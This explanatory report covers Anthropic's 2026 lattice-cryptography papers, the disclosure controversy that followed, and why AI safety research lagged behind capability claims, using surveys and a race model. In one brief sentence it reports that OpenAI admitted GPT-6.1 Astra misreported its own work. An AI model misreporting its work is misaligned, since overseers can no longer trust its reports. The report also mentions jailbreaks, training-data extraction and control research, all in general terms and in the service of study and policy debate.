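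Slower growth does not make a method faster at every size. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes *n* to the power of 10 log₂ *n*:

| Size, *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁶⁴⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ steps |

The new attack is far better at the larger size but useless at the smaller one. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both keep *n* at 256. Their stronger versions add more parts instead of using larger ones, so they do not grow in the way that gives the attack its advantage.

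CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported the number as qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and noted that such a machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. CIRG's text refers to operations, but the attack is impossible in practice on either reading.

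Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Three other papers published with it raised the company's confidence in unstructured ones. CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon but did not know whether it would ever threaten a working system. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, to combine codes based on different mathematics where possible, and to build systems that let them replace a code quickly. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that NIST has also chosen a backup, HQC, which uses different mathematics.

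### From a private paper to a public scare

Published accounts of the episode sometimes differ by a day, but the order of events is clear:

- **15–16 November:** Anthropic shared its results with cryptographers and the US government.
- **24–29 November:** Rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA.
- **30 November:** Anthropic published the papers, and CIRG published its assessment.
- **2 December:** US agencies warned of discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use.
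- **5 December:** OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses unrelated to the lattice papers.

CIRG says Anthropic shared the results on 16 November. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* reports that an Anthropic employee posted the 283-page paper the night before, in the Slack channel of an MIT workshop. The employee had been invited but was not attending, and asked the group to show the paper only to close collaborators. Anthropic may have followed up more formally, or CIRG may have counted from the morning when its members began comparing notes.

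The sources also differ on when Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, made his comment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) gives 24 November, and Mowshowitz gives the 25th. Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" the companies had important cryptographic discoveries. He also mentioned rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA, but did not know how much to believe them. He later crossed out the comment.

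*Nature* asked on 26 November whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and *The Guardian* followed on the 28th. Aaronson had written on the 27th that a coming breakthrough would not endanger systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The RSA rumour continued anyway, and on the 29th Elon Musk told his nearly 240 million followers that he had heard the rumour from a few people.

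The same day, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis posted a link to CIRG's new website, which promised a statement but did not yet contain one. Many people took this as a sign of an emergency, but about seven hours later Weis explained that he was only sharing the link. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, Mallory Knodel (2026) saw some irony in the alarm, since the cryptographers had formed the group to give calm advice.

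Anthropic released the papers at about 6 p.m. on Monday, 30 November. Some reports give the date as 1 December because it was already Tuesday in much of the world. The papers did not concern RSA.

### The weaknesses that remain unpublished

Two days later, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptographic systems in use. In a joint statement, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the advice.

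In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic explained that this government warning referred to weaknesses their researchers had found separately while testing unreleased models, not to the lattice papers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) had understandably connected the warning with those papers before the statement.

| | Published lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
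|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| What they affect | The mathematics behind two new standards | Some cryptography already protecting the internet |
| Are NIST's new standards in practical danger? | No | No, according to the companies |
| What outsiders can check | The papers and proofs | Nothing about the method |

OpenAI and Anthropic did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Johnson (2026) reported on 6 December, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries broke any code completely or only weakened the assumptions behind it.

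Moving to the new codes is still the better choice, even though the lattice results slightly lower confidence in them. The lattice attack cannot break the new codes at the sizes people use, and the companies say the new codes do not have the unpublished weaknesses that lower confidence in some old ones.

### The case for keeping the methods secret

No single patch can fix a mathematical weakness in a cryptographic algorithm for every user. Many applications and devices include their own copies of an algorithm, so organisations must update them separately, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to replace the algorithms that set up secret keys in their most important systems, until the end of 2031 to replace the signature algorithms in those systems, and until 2035 to finish the rest.

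OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027. If two rich companies that know what is wrong need that long, a 90-day deadline would expose nearly everyone else, which is a strong reason to withhold the methods. Another is that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, according to an NSA warning explained in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Replacing a company's code would not protect the messages they have already copied.

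The companies also kept the exact dates of their discoveries private, so outsiders cannot check their claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". OpenAI and Anthropic set no date for publishing the details, and the long migration makes it hard to choose one.

Reporting to the US government also differs from reporting to a vendor. A vendor has little reason to leave its own product broken, but the NSA also intercepts foreign messages, so it can gain from a weakness that others have not fixed. In this case the agency publicly urged people to replace the old codes, but without the dates, outsiders cannot tell how quickly it did so.

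Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA had known of the weakness for years and spoke up only once AI could find it. Wang infers this from which codes the agency has recommended, and no official has confirmed it. In *Chinese cybersecurity expert*, China's state-run Global Times made a less speculative complaint, arguing that if only a few foreign models can find and fix such flaws, foreigners will decide when other countries can begin to defend themselves. The newspaper has an interest in promoting Chinese models, but people everywhere use the same mathematics, and only some governments had early access to the findings.

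### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposed calls to restrict American AI companies' research on cryptography. Her article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), supported careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten working systems, but distinguished this from slowing the discoveries themselves. She argued that nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. The article disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

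Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument. If both did so within months, a third group with a strong model might do the same. A ban on American research would leave the weakness in place and could delay the warning. The separate discoveries are also a reason not to rely on secrecy for long.

Her argument is less convincing as a defence of research that stays secret. People trust a code because they know many experts have tried and failed to break it. CIRG asked AI companies to reveal what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had put in. One of its members, Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, also wanted academic cryptographers to have access to the strongest models and enough computing time to use them.

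OpenAI and Anthropic quoted Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may hinder criminals, but they could also stop an academic from testing a code before a bank adopts it, unless the companies make exceptions.

### Whether to name the affected codes

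Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, criticised the official communications on the evening of 2 December. He wanted those who knew about the weaknesses to at least name the affected algorithms. Because there is no central vendor, each organisation has to decide which systems to replace first. A hospital with two old systems that use different codes can't make that decision well without knowing which code is weak.

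The objection to naming a flawed code is that this draws attention to it, and anyone can then use an AI model to try repeatedly to break it. The NSA's advice partly avoids this problem, because an organisation that replaces all its old codes does not need to know which one failed. But organisations that cannot replace all their codes at once would benefit most from knowing.

The name was also difficult to keep secret once defenders acted. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256, a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many internet connections. Wang inferred from this and other clues that the discoveries affected elliptic curves and not RSA, but officials had not confirmed this as of 6 December. If Wang is right, attackers who follow the subject closely could have inferred the same thing, while a small hospital's staff probably did not.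 Buterin's proposal therefore seems reasonable for names, though it would not justify publishing the methods.

### The complaints about communication

Most of the anger concerned the lattice papers. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the companies' silence "a clown show". Kostas Chalkias, who co-founded a blockchain company, complained that people had lost sleep and paid consultants to prepare for an emergency that did not exist. James Lyne of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, wished the companies had denied the wilder claims sooner. He thought the agencies' careful warning on 2 December was a model for such disclosures.

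Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had received a draft, reassured people on 30 November that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. The next day, in remarks quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he asked why this had been left to "random folks like me". Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell told CNN that Anthropic's publication date kept moving and that he did not feel entitled to announce someone else's result.

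Mowshowitz defended Anthropic, arguing that critics blamed it for other people's rumours and wrongly assumed that nothing else was going on. He was right about the second point, but that doesn't excuse Anthropic's handling of the lattice paper. The attack endangered nobody, so nothing needed fixing before publication. The two weeks of secrecy mainly allowed time to check the mathematics, and Anthropic could have announced a publication date while the checks continued.

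Anthropic could also have said on 28 November that the coming paper did not concern RSA. But it might not have been able to say honestly that its models had found no problem with any code in use. The companies said they had found the other weaknesses "in recent months", so Anthropic probably knew about at least some of them by then.

Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026) suggested short, dated statements that separate what experts know from what must stay confidential and what people should do. It compared the scare with the asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025, the European Space Agency put the chance of an impact at 2.8%, then cut it to 0.001% a week later as it gathered more observations. Cryptographers could adopt the dates and plain language, but regular updates would be harder because if they stopped confirming each week that a certain code was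 safe, their silence might suggest they had found a flaw.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

People outside the companies also find flaws in AI models, such as ways around a chatbot's safety rules. These flaws are usually easier to handle than a weakness in mathematics, because the company that runs an online model can change it. In 2023, for instance, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce personal information from its training data, told OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing.

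Many flaws in models are harder to reproduce or fix than software bugs. A model may give a bad answer only some of the time, and one trained to refuse a dangerous request may still answer a reworded version. Researchers who looked for such flaws also risked breaking a company's terms of use. In March 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions.

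The following year, Shayne Longpre and more than 30 colleagues from AI, computer security and law developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They made three main proposals:

- **Standard reports.** Researchers would use a common form to record the version of the model, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and whom it might harm.
- **Legal protection.** Companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who followed clear rules.
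- **Shared coordination.** A common system would pass reports to every developer and business that a flaw might affect.

Suppose a pharmacist notices that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a children's medicine in about one answer out of 20. A screenshot doesn't help the company much, because its engineers may ask the same question ten times and see nothing wrong. A standard report would include how often the error occurs and in which version. Other businesses may have built health apps on the same model. The pharmacist has no way of knowing who they are, but a coordination centre could warn them.

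Companies adopted some of these ideas, mainly for the dangers that worried them most. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 to approved testers who could get past certain safeguards against biological misuse. Google opened a reward programme for AI security flaws that October, but it excluded ways of making a model produce forbidden content and asked people to report those through its products' feedback tools. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities with one another, but the agreement did not give outside researchers a place to send reports.

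The protection against suspended accounts matters more now that companies filter questions about hacking and cryptography. Chinese researchers told Global Times that asking security questions could lead American companies to check their identity or suspend their accounts. Anthropic has a programme that lets approved security professionals work without some of these filters. The pharmacist would not need that programme, but would not qualify for the biology rewards either. They would probably have to use the ordinary feedback button.

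## Why discussion of safety lagged behind claims of capability

Most machine-learning researchers favoured more work on AI safety, but few published it at the field's main conferences. In 2019, nine of the 2,701 papers at three leading conferences were about safety. That autumn, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two of those conferences, and 68% said safety should have higher priority.

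Discussion of safety may have lagged because of what researchers believed, or because of what their careers and employers rewarded. Several explanations could be true at once, since a professor and a company lawyer have different reasons to keep quiet about risks.

### Safety's share of AI research

The count of nine comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by their titles and abstracts. Safety's share grew fastest after 2023, when it was 1.5%. It reached 4.2% the next year and 8.3% in 2026, although the last figure covers only two of the three conferences. Other studies counted different sets of papers:

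| Papers counted | Period | Share about safety |
|---|---|---|
| All AI research | 2017–2022 | About 2% |
| Ten conferences, including three on ethics | 2020 to 2025 | Rose from 0.5% to 6.4% |
| Three machine-learning conferences | 2019 to 2026 | Rose from 0.3% to 8.3% |
| Generative-AI papers from selected universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | 14% |
| Generative-AI papers from selected companies | January 2020 to March 2025 | 20% |

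The first estimate is from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), as reported in DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found an especially large rise in 2023. The ten-conference figures are from Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026), and the last two rows are from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). The shares in those two rows are high partly because they include work on reliability, which the conference studies count separately.

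The conference counts miss much of the safety work that researchers publish at workshops or on websites. Of the safety papers they include, five of nine in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from people outside the groups that had long specialised in the subject.

An increase in safety papers does not mean that researchers working on other topics discuss harm. At EMNLP in 2025, about half of the main-track authors did not even claim to have discussed the risks of their work.

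### Harm that seemed remote

Many researchers thought there was little to warn about. Participants at Lake Como in 1972 wrote that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and the 2009 AAAI panel was sceptical that people would lose control of machines. In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Researchers who held such views had no reason to put a warning in a paper on image recognition.

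The rise in safety papers after chatbots became widespread fits this explanation, but the explanation can't account for silence about harms that weak systems could already cause, such as surveillance. Changes in researchers' beliefs also fit it poorly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, found that between 2022 and 2023 researchers brought forward their forecasts of human-level performance by 13 to 48 years, depending on the wording of the question. If they had been calm because such systems seemed distant, they should have become much more worried. Instead, the share who wanted more priority for safety barely changed, and the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%.

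Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a harsher explanation in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, arguing that many of his colleagues were in denial. Their field's goal was to build machines as intelligent as people, yet they answered warnings by saying that nobody would succeed. Russell compared them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the fuel will run out first. He also described deflection, in which people admit there is a problem but argue that nobody can do anything about it, or change the subject to AI's benefits.

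Some of Russell's critics gave reasons for rejecting the danger. Melanie Mitchell doubted that a machine could be superhumanly intelligent and still lack the common sense to understand what people meant by an instruction. Yann LeCun argued that machines would not seek power unless someone built in the desire for it, and that engineers would correct a badly chosen goal. These arguments may be wrong, but a person who makes them has considered the problem. The charge of denial is also hard to test, because an accuser can treat every counterargument as more evidence of denial.

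Grace's survey provides a partial test. Respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on at the time. A researcher could reasonably accept that a problem was important and still leave it for later if there was no system on which to test a solution, although this reason weakened as the systems improved.

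### Responsibility that belongs to someone else

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI. All 20 thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of research, but none did so proactively. They usually did so when a grant application or conference form required it, or when something had already gone wrong. Eighteen had worked on a project that had unintended consequences, and three of them had dropped a project or idea as a result.

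The interviewees gave several reasons for leaving the problem to others:

- Some thought their work would do little harm because a university prototype was only an early step, and some said colleagues left the consequences to policymakers.
- Some relied on university ethics boards, although US rules bar those boards from considering a project's effects on society.
- Some thought their good intentions made harm unlikely. One said that because the research aimed to reduce a problem, it made no sense to worry about negative consequences.
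- One had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because it was "kind of why they were funding us".

These beliefs would keep warnings out of papers even when researchers knew about a danger. The interviews are good evidence of how such reasoning works but poor evidence of how common it is, because Do and colleagues chose the 20 people for variety rather than at random.

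A much larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found a similar attitude. When researchers were asked to name their biggest worry, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what users do with AI, such as using it maliciously or trusting it blindly. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses.

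However, two-thirds of the people in the same survey agreed that those who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Some respondents may have been thinking of companies rather than themselves, but the result still makes it hard to argue that most researchers regard technology as neutral. More likely, they accept responsibility in general but seldom think it applies to the paper they are writing.

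### Little training in foreseeing harm

Researchers may also fail to warn of a danger because nobody taught them how to look for one. A new professor told Do and colleagues of feeling responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". Students often relied on their advisers to spot problems, while several professors assumed that students had learned about ethics in their courses. Each group could therefore leave the problem to the other. None of the study's 20 participants reported using the card sets that designers have made to help people think through a technology's effects.

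Lack of training probably explains why some warnings were poor better than it explains why others were missing. Most NeurIPS authors attempted an impact statement in 2020, when the conference required one, and most left it out a year later, when it was optional. Better training might have improved the vague statements of 2020, but authors who wrote one that year could have written another in 2021.

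### Fear for funding

Donald Michie organised the Lake Como meeting, which produced a list of dangers. By the time he added a list of benefits, he was worried about money. At AAAI's 1984 panel, researchers discussed whether disappointed funders would abandon them. A scientist who expects critics to use any admission against the field has a reason to keep doubts private. One interviewee told Do and colleagues that researchers typically describe their work's impact positively when they apply for grants.

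Such fears make most sense when a few government agencies could end a whole line of research. They matter less to companies that fund their own research. By the 2020s, some researchers could also get funding because they worked on safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that 120 safety papers credited the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, more than ten times the number that credited any other philanthropic funder.

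### Stigma

A researcher who talked about human extinction could seem to have confused science with science fiction. If many researchers kept quiet for this reason, each might conclude that nobody else was worried, and they would stay quiet even if most of them were privately worried.

There is evidence of such a climate in the 2023 survey, in which 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Critics who worry about present-day harms have been suspicious too. Silva and Oduro cite an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces much of the AI safety movement's thinking to eugenics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected that Grace's survey was biased because AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism,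 a movement whose donors have supported campaigns about AI and extinction.

But this stigma applies mainly to talk of catastrophe. Nobody looked foolish for writing that a face-recognition program made more mistakes with some groups of people, yet influential papers seldom mentioned such harms either. The stigma also seems to have weakened. Thousands of people signed the cautious open letter of 2015, and by 2026 most new safety papers came from researchers with no known tie to the safety movement.

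### Careers and measurement

The people Do and colleagues interviewed often blamed the pressure to publish. One said that stopping to consider consequences conflicted with the urge to keep going and get results. An associate professor complained that some AI researchers could start a project and finish writing a paper within three months. Do and colleagues connected this to the sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 theory that people can overlook side effects because they concentrate so hard on the result they want.

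Benchmarks encourage a focus on capability because they give authors and reviewers a number to compare, while safety has fewer agreed scores. Almost all the influential papers that Birhane and colleagues studied promoted performance. Navaie plans to check how well at least 30 alignment papers support their claims, with two readings of each, which should give firmer results than the ten-paper pilot.

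If measurement matters, it should affect both how many researchers work on safety and which safety problems they choose. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, accounted for 657 of the 2,328 papers in the three-conference count. Only nine were about control, or limiting the damage a model could do if it tried to cause harm. But much safety work appears outside conferences, so measurement may not be the only reason interpretability papers outnumbered control papers.

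The rapid growth of safety research complicates this explanation. Leading conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year, so researchers can build careers on them. The incentives have changed less for researchers in other areas. Someone who improves a translation program still gets little credit for a careful paragraph about its dangers.

### Liability

A company that documents a danger may help someone sue it later. If its safety report says its chatbot sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, a patient's lawyer can use the report to show that the company knew. Some participants in a 2026 workshop on estimating AI risks wanted legal protection for those who report. Dario Amodei wanted to keep flexibility about legally enforceable promises.

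Few people in universities expect a lawsuit over a conference paper, so liability cannot explain much of the silence about safety there. It also did not stop Anthropic from publishing a 244-page system card. A warning can also protect its author, because a company that hid a known danger may look worse in court than one that disclosed it.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that safety and reliability made up a larger share of generative-AI papers from companies than of those from universities. One would expect the opposite if lawyers were suppressing the whole subject. Companies concentrated on testing and alignment, which also improve the product. They studied the risks that appear after people start using a model much less, although these are the most likely to lead to a lawsuit. Fear of liability could explain this pattern, but so could a preference for research that helps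 sell the product.

### The race model

Competition can lead developers to take less care than any of them would like. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how with a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. It has these parts:

- There are *n* teams.
- Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
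- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much teams dislike losing to one another, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

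If *µ* is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions. Teams gain little from recklessness when *µ* is large, because differences in ability then matter more.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses

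*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that formula gives 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If both start with safety at 0.8 and one cuts its safety to 0.79, that team's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth about 0.8 to the team, because its AI has roughly an 80% chance of working and it gets nothing if it loses. The extra chance of winning is therefore worth 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008.

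The cut also makes the team's AI one percentage point more likely to fail. This matters in the half of all races that the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut. Its rival reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The race then has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Both teams would have been better off with complete safety, since each would still have won half the time, but neither gains by returning to it alone.

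Applying the model's formulas to a few other cases gives these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

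The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when winning depends more on ability than on risk-taking. More surprisingly, it is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Teams that know they are weak take more risks, since they have little chance of winning otherwise. If every team's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the next team allows.

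The results depend on several strong assumptions. One is that the first AI determines the outcome for everyone, so finishing second brings no reward and there is no chance to learn from a smaller accident. Another is that every precaution slows development, although in practice some safety work also makes a model more useful. The results also assume that customers do not prefer a careful company, no government punishes a reckless one, and teams cannot make agreements and check that others keep them. Changing any of these assumptions could remove much of the pressure to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggested that teams could reduce the danger by building trust or merging.

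The model covers the precautions teams take, so it only indirectly explains why they say little about safety. A team that has cut its testing will have less to report, and a team in a hurry may not take the time to write about safety. The model applies more directly to capability claims, because a company that announces how strong its system is gives rivals information that may change their behaviour. With two teams and low enmity (*e* = 0.5), making capabilities public is safer than each team knowing only its own, but it is more dangerous when enmity is high and success depends more on ability (*µ* = 2).

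Some people inside the companies describe such a race. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. But both companies held back AI models that year. In the version of the race model where capabilities are public, a leader chooses complete safety only if it is far enough ahead or does not greatly mind losing.

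### Unconcerned, or concerned and silent

Surveys can help show whether researchers were untroubled or were worried and said little. Three large ones asked related questions:

| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% wanted more priority for safety |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% wanted more priority for safety |
| 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | 3% named an existential risk, such as human extinction, as their main worry |

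In 2016, only 47% of the AI researchers surveyed wanted safety to have more priority. Zhang and colleagues found 68% in 2019, but they had changed the definition of safety, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Grace's 2023 survey found 70%. It kept the 2016 definition for some respondents and added an example about bias for others, which made no significant difference to the answers. The rise from 47% to 70% is therefore better evidence that opinion changed.

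People who care about safety may be more likely to answer such surveys. But even if everyone who ignored the 2019 survey was indifferent, about 12% of those invited wanted more work on safety when 0.3% of conference papers were about it, a gap too large for lack of concern to explain. The concern may not have been very strong, though. It is easy to say that society should do more, and only about a third of the 59% who supported review before publication agreed strongly.

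The 3% in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is compatible with Grace's survey, in which 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, because the questions were different. A researcher can believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fake news. O'Donovan and colleagues also separately counted another 4% of answers, which were about alignment and control.

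O'Donovan and colleagues criticised Grace's survey for treating researchers as forecasters. Grace had already defended it against earlier critics, telling Scientific American that it was important to know whether most researchers considered extinction a concern, and had discussed its methods in more detail in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 report itself warns that experts often forecast badly, citing an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the danger differed nearly a million-fold depending on how the experimenters asked.

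The newest survey is much smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, put the share who wanted to slow or stop it at more than half. About 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet almost half expected AI to be good for people in the long run. Even if Cybernews had chosen the respondents at random, the sample is so small that each percentage could be wrong by about ten points.

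There is more direct evidence of silence inside companies, but it is weak. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted and 40% cited fear of losing company shares. The question grouped safety concerns with capability and accuracy concerns, so a worker who once kept quiet about a wrong number on a slide would count.

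Coxon claimed that many colleagues privately feared AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several then spoke publicly. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years above 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. These are individual views, but they show that some researchers held stronger fears than their companies' announcements conveyed.

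AI workers have also spoken up against particular projects. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyse images, and Google did not renew it. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, though people do not always carry out such threats.

### The view that only some harms were neglected

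Silva and Oduro dispute what counts as safety. They argue that the field treats weapons, hacking and loss of control as catastrophes but racism as bias. Most companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers in their study mentioned race, and none made it central.

That last result is partly due to the method. Silva and Oduro put each paper in only one category, and their definition of AI ethics included discrimination. A paper mainly about racial harm would therefore usually count as ethics, however dangerous the harm was. The comparison is better evidence of how the field divides its subjects than of how much attention each harm receives.

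The lag looks different when ethics papers are counted along with safety papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) collected 6,442 papers and found that 44.6% used only safety terms, 45.9% used only ethics terms and 9.5% used both, so a study that counts only safety papers could miss nearly half of this work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that safety research had grown since 2016 and that much of it concerned concrete problems, such as how a program can learn by trial and error without doing damage.

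Some AI researchers were already studying harm by 2019. They had documented racial differences in the accuracy of face analysis and a health program that referred too few Black patients for extra care. But this work does not rule out a general lag. Birhane and colleagues looked for mentions of any negative consequences, including discrimination, and found them in almost none of the influential papers they studied.

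### Warnings that advertise

A warning can also work as an advertisement. If a company announces that its model could break into almost any computer, buyers learn that it is very good with code. In 2021, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that condemns a technology while accepting exaggerated claims about it. Critics made a similar complaint about GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview. On this view, talking more about danger does not correct excessive capability claims, because some warnings are also claims of capability.

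In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 5% of researchers named hype as their main concern, more than named extinction. The share was 10% among those who did not think artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine with human-level ability across most tasks) was inevitable.

The argument best explains why a company would call its current model safe and its next one terrifyingly powerful, although an honest company would say the same if it were true. It doesn't explain warnings about faults as well, since OpenAI gained little prestige by admitting that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work. It also doesn't explain why someone would resign to give a warning. Frightening people is a risky way to sell a product. The day after Coxon resigned, a poll of more than 1,300 likely US voters found that 68% supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

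### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about what happens as AI systems become more powerful:

| Explanation | Expected change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Harm seemed remote | Researchers discuss danger more as it comes closer | Safety papers multiplied, but many researchers already wanted more safety work in 2019 |
| Responsibility lies with others | Little change, since users and governments still seem responsible | Many authors in 2025 still marked questions about risk "not applicable" |
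| Lack of training | Little change until teaching improves | Requiring a statement had an immediate effect without new training |
| Fear for funding | More openness when money is plentiful, less when critics threaten to cut it | Safety research now attracts money of its own |
| Stigma | A sudden rise once respected people speak out | Safety's share of papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 |
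| Careers and measurement | More work on dangers that researchers can score | Most safety papers rely on automated metrics |
| Liability | Companies write more cautiously as real harm becomes likelier | Companies publish long reports but study risks after release less |
| Racing | Less precaution and more secrecy as the prize comes closer | Mixed, since companies disclose less about training but have held back some models |
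| Advertising | Loud warnings about power and quiet ones about faults | Mixed, since companies have also admitted faults |

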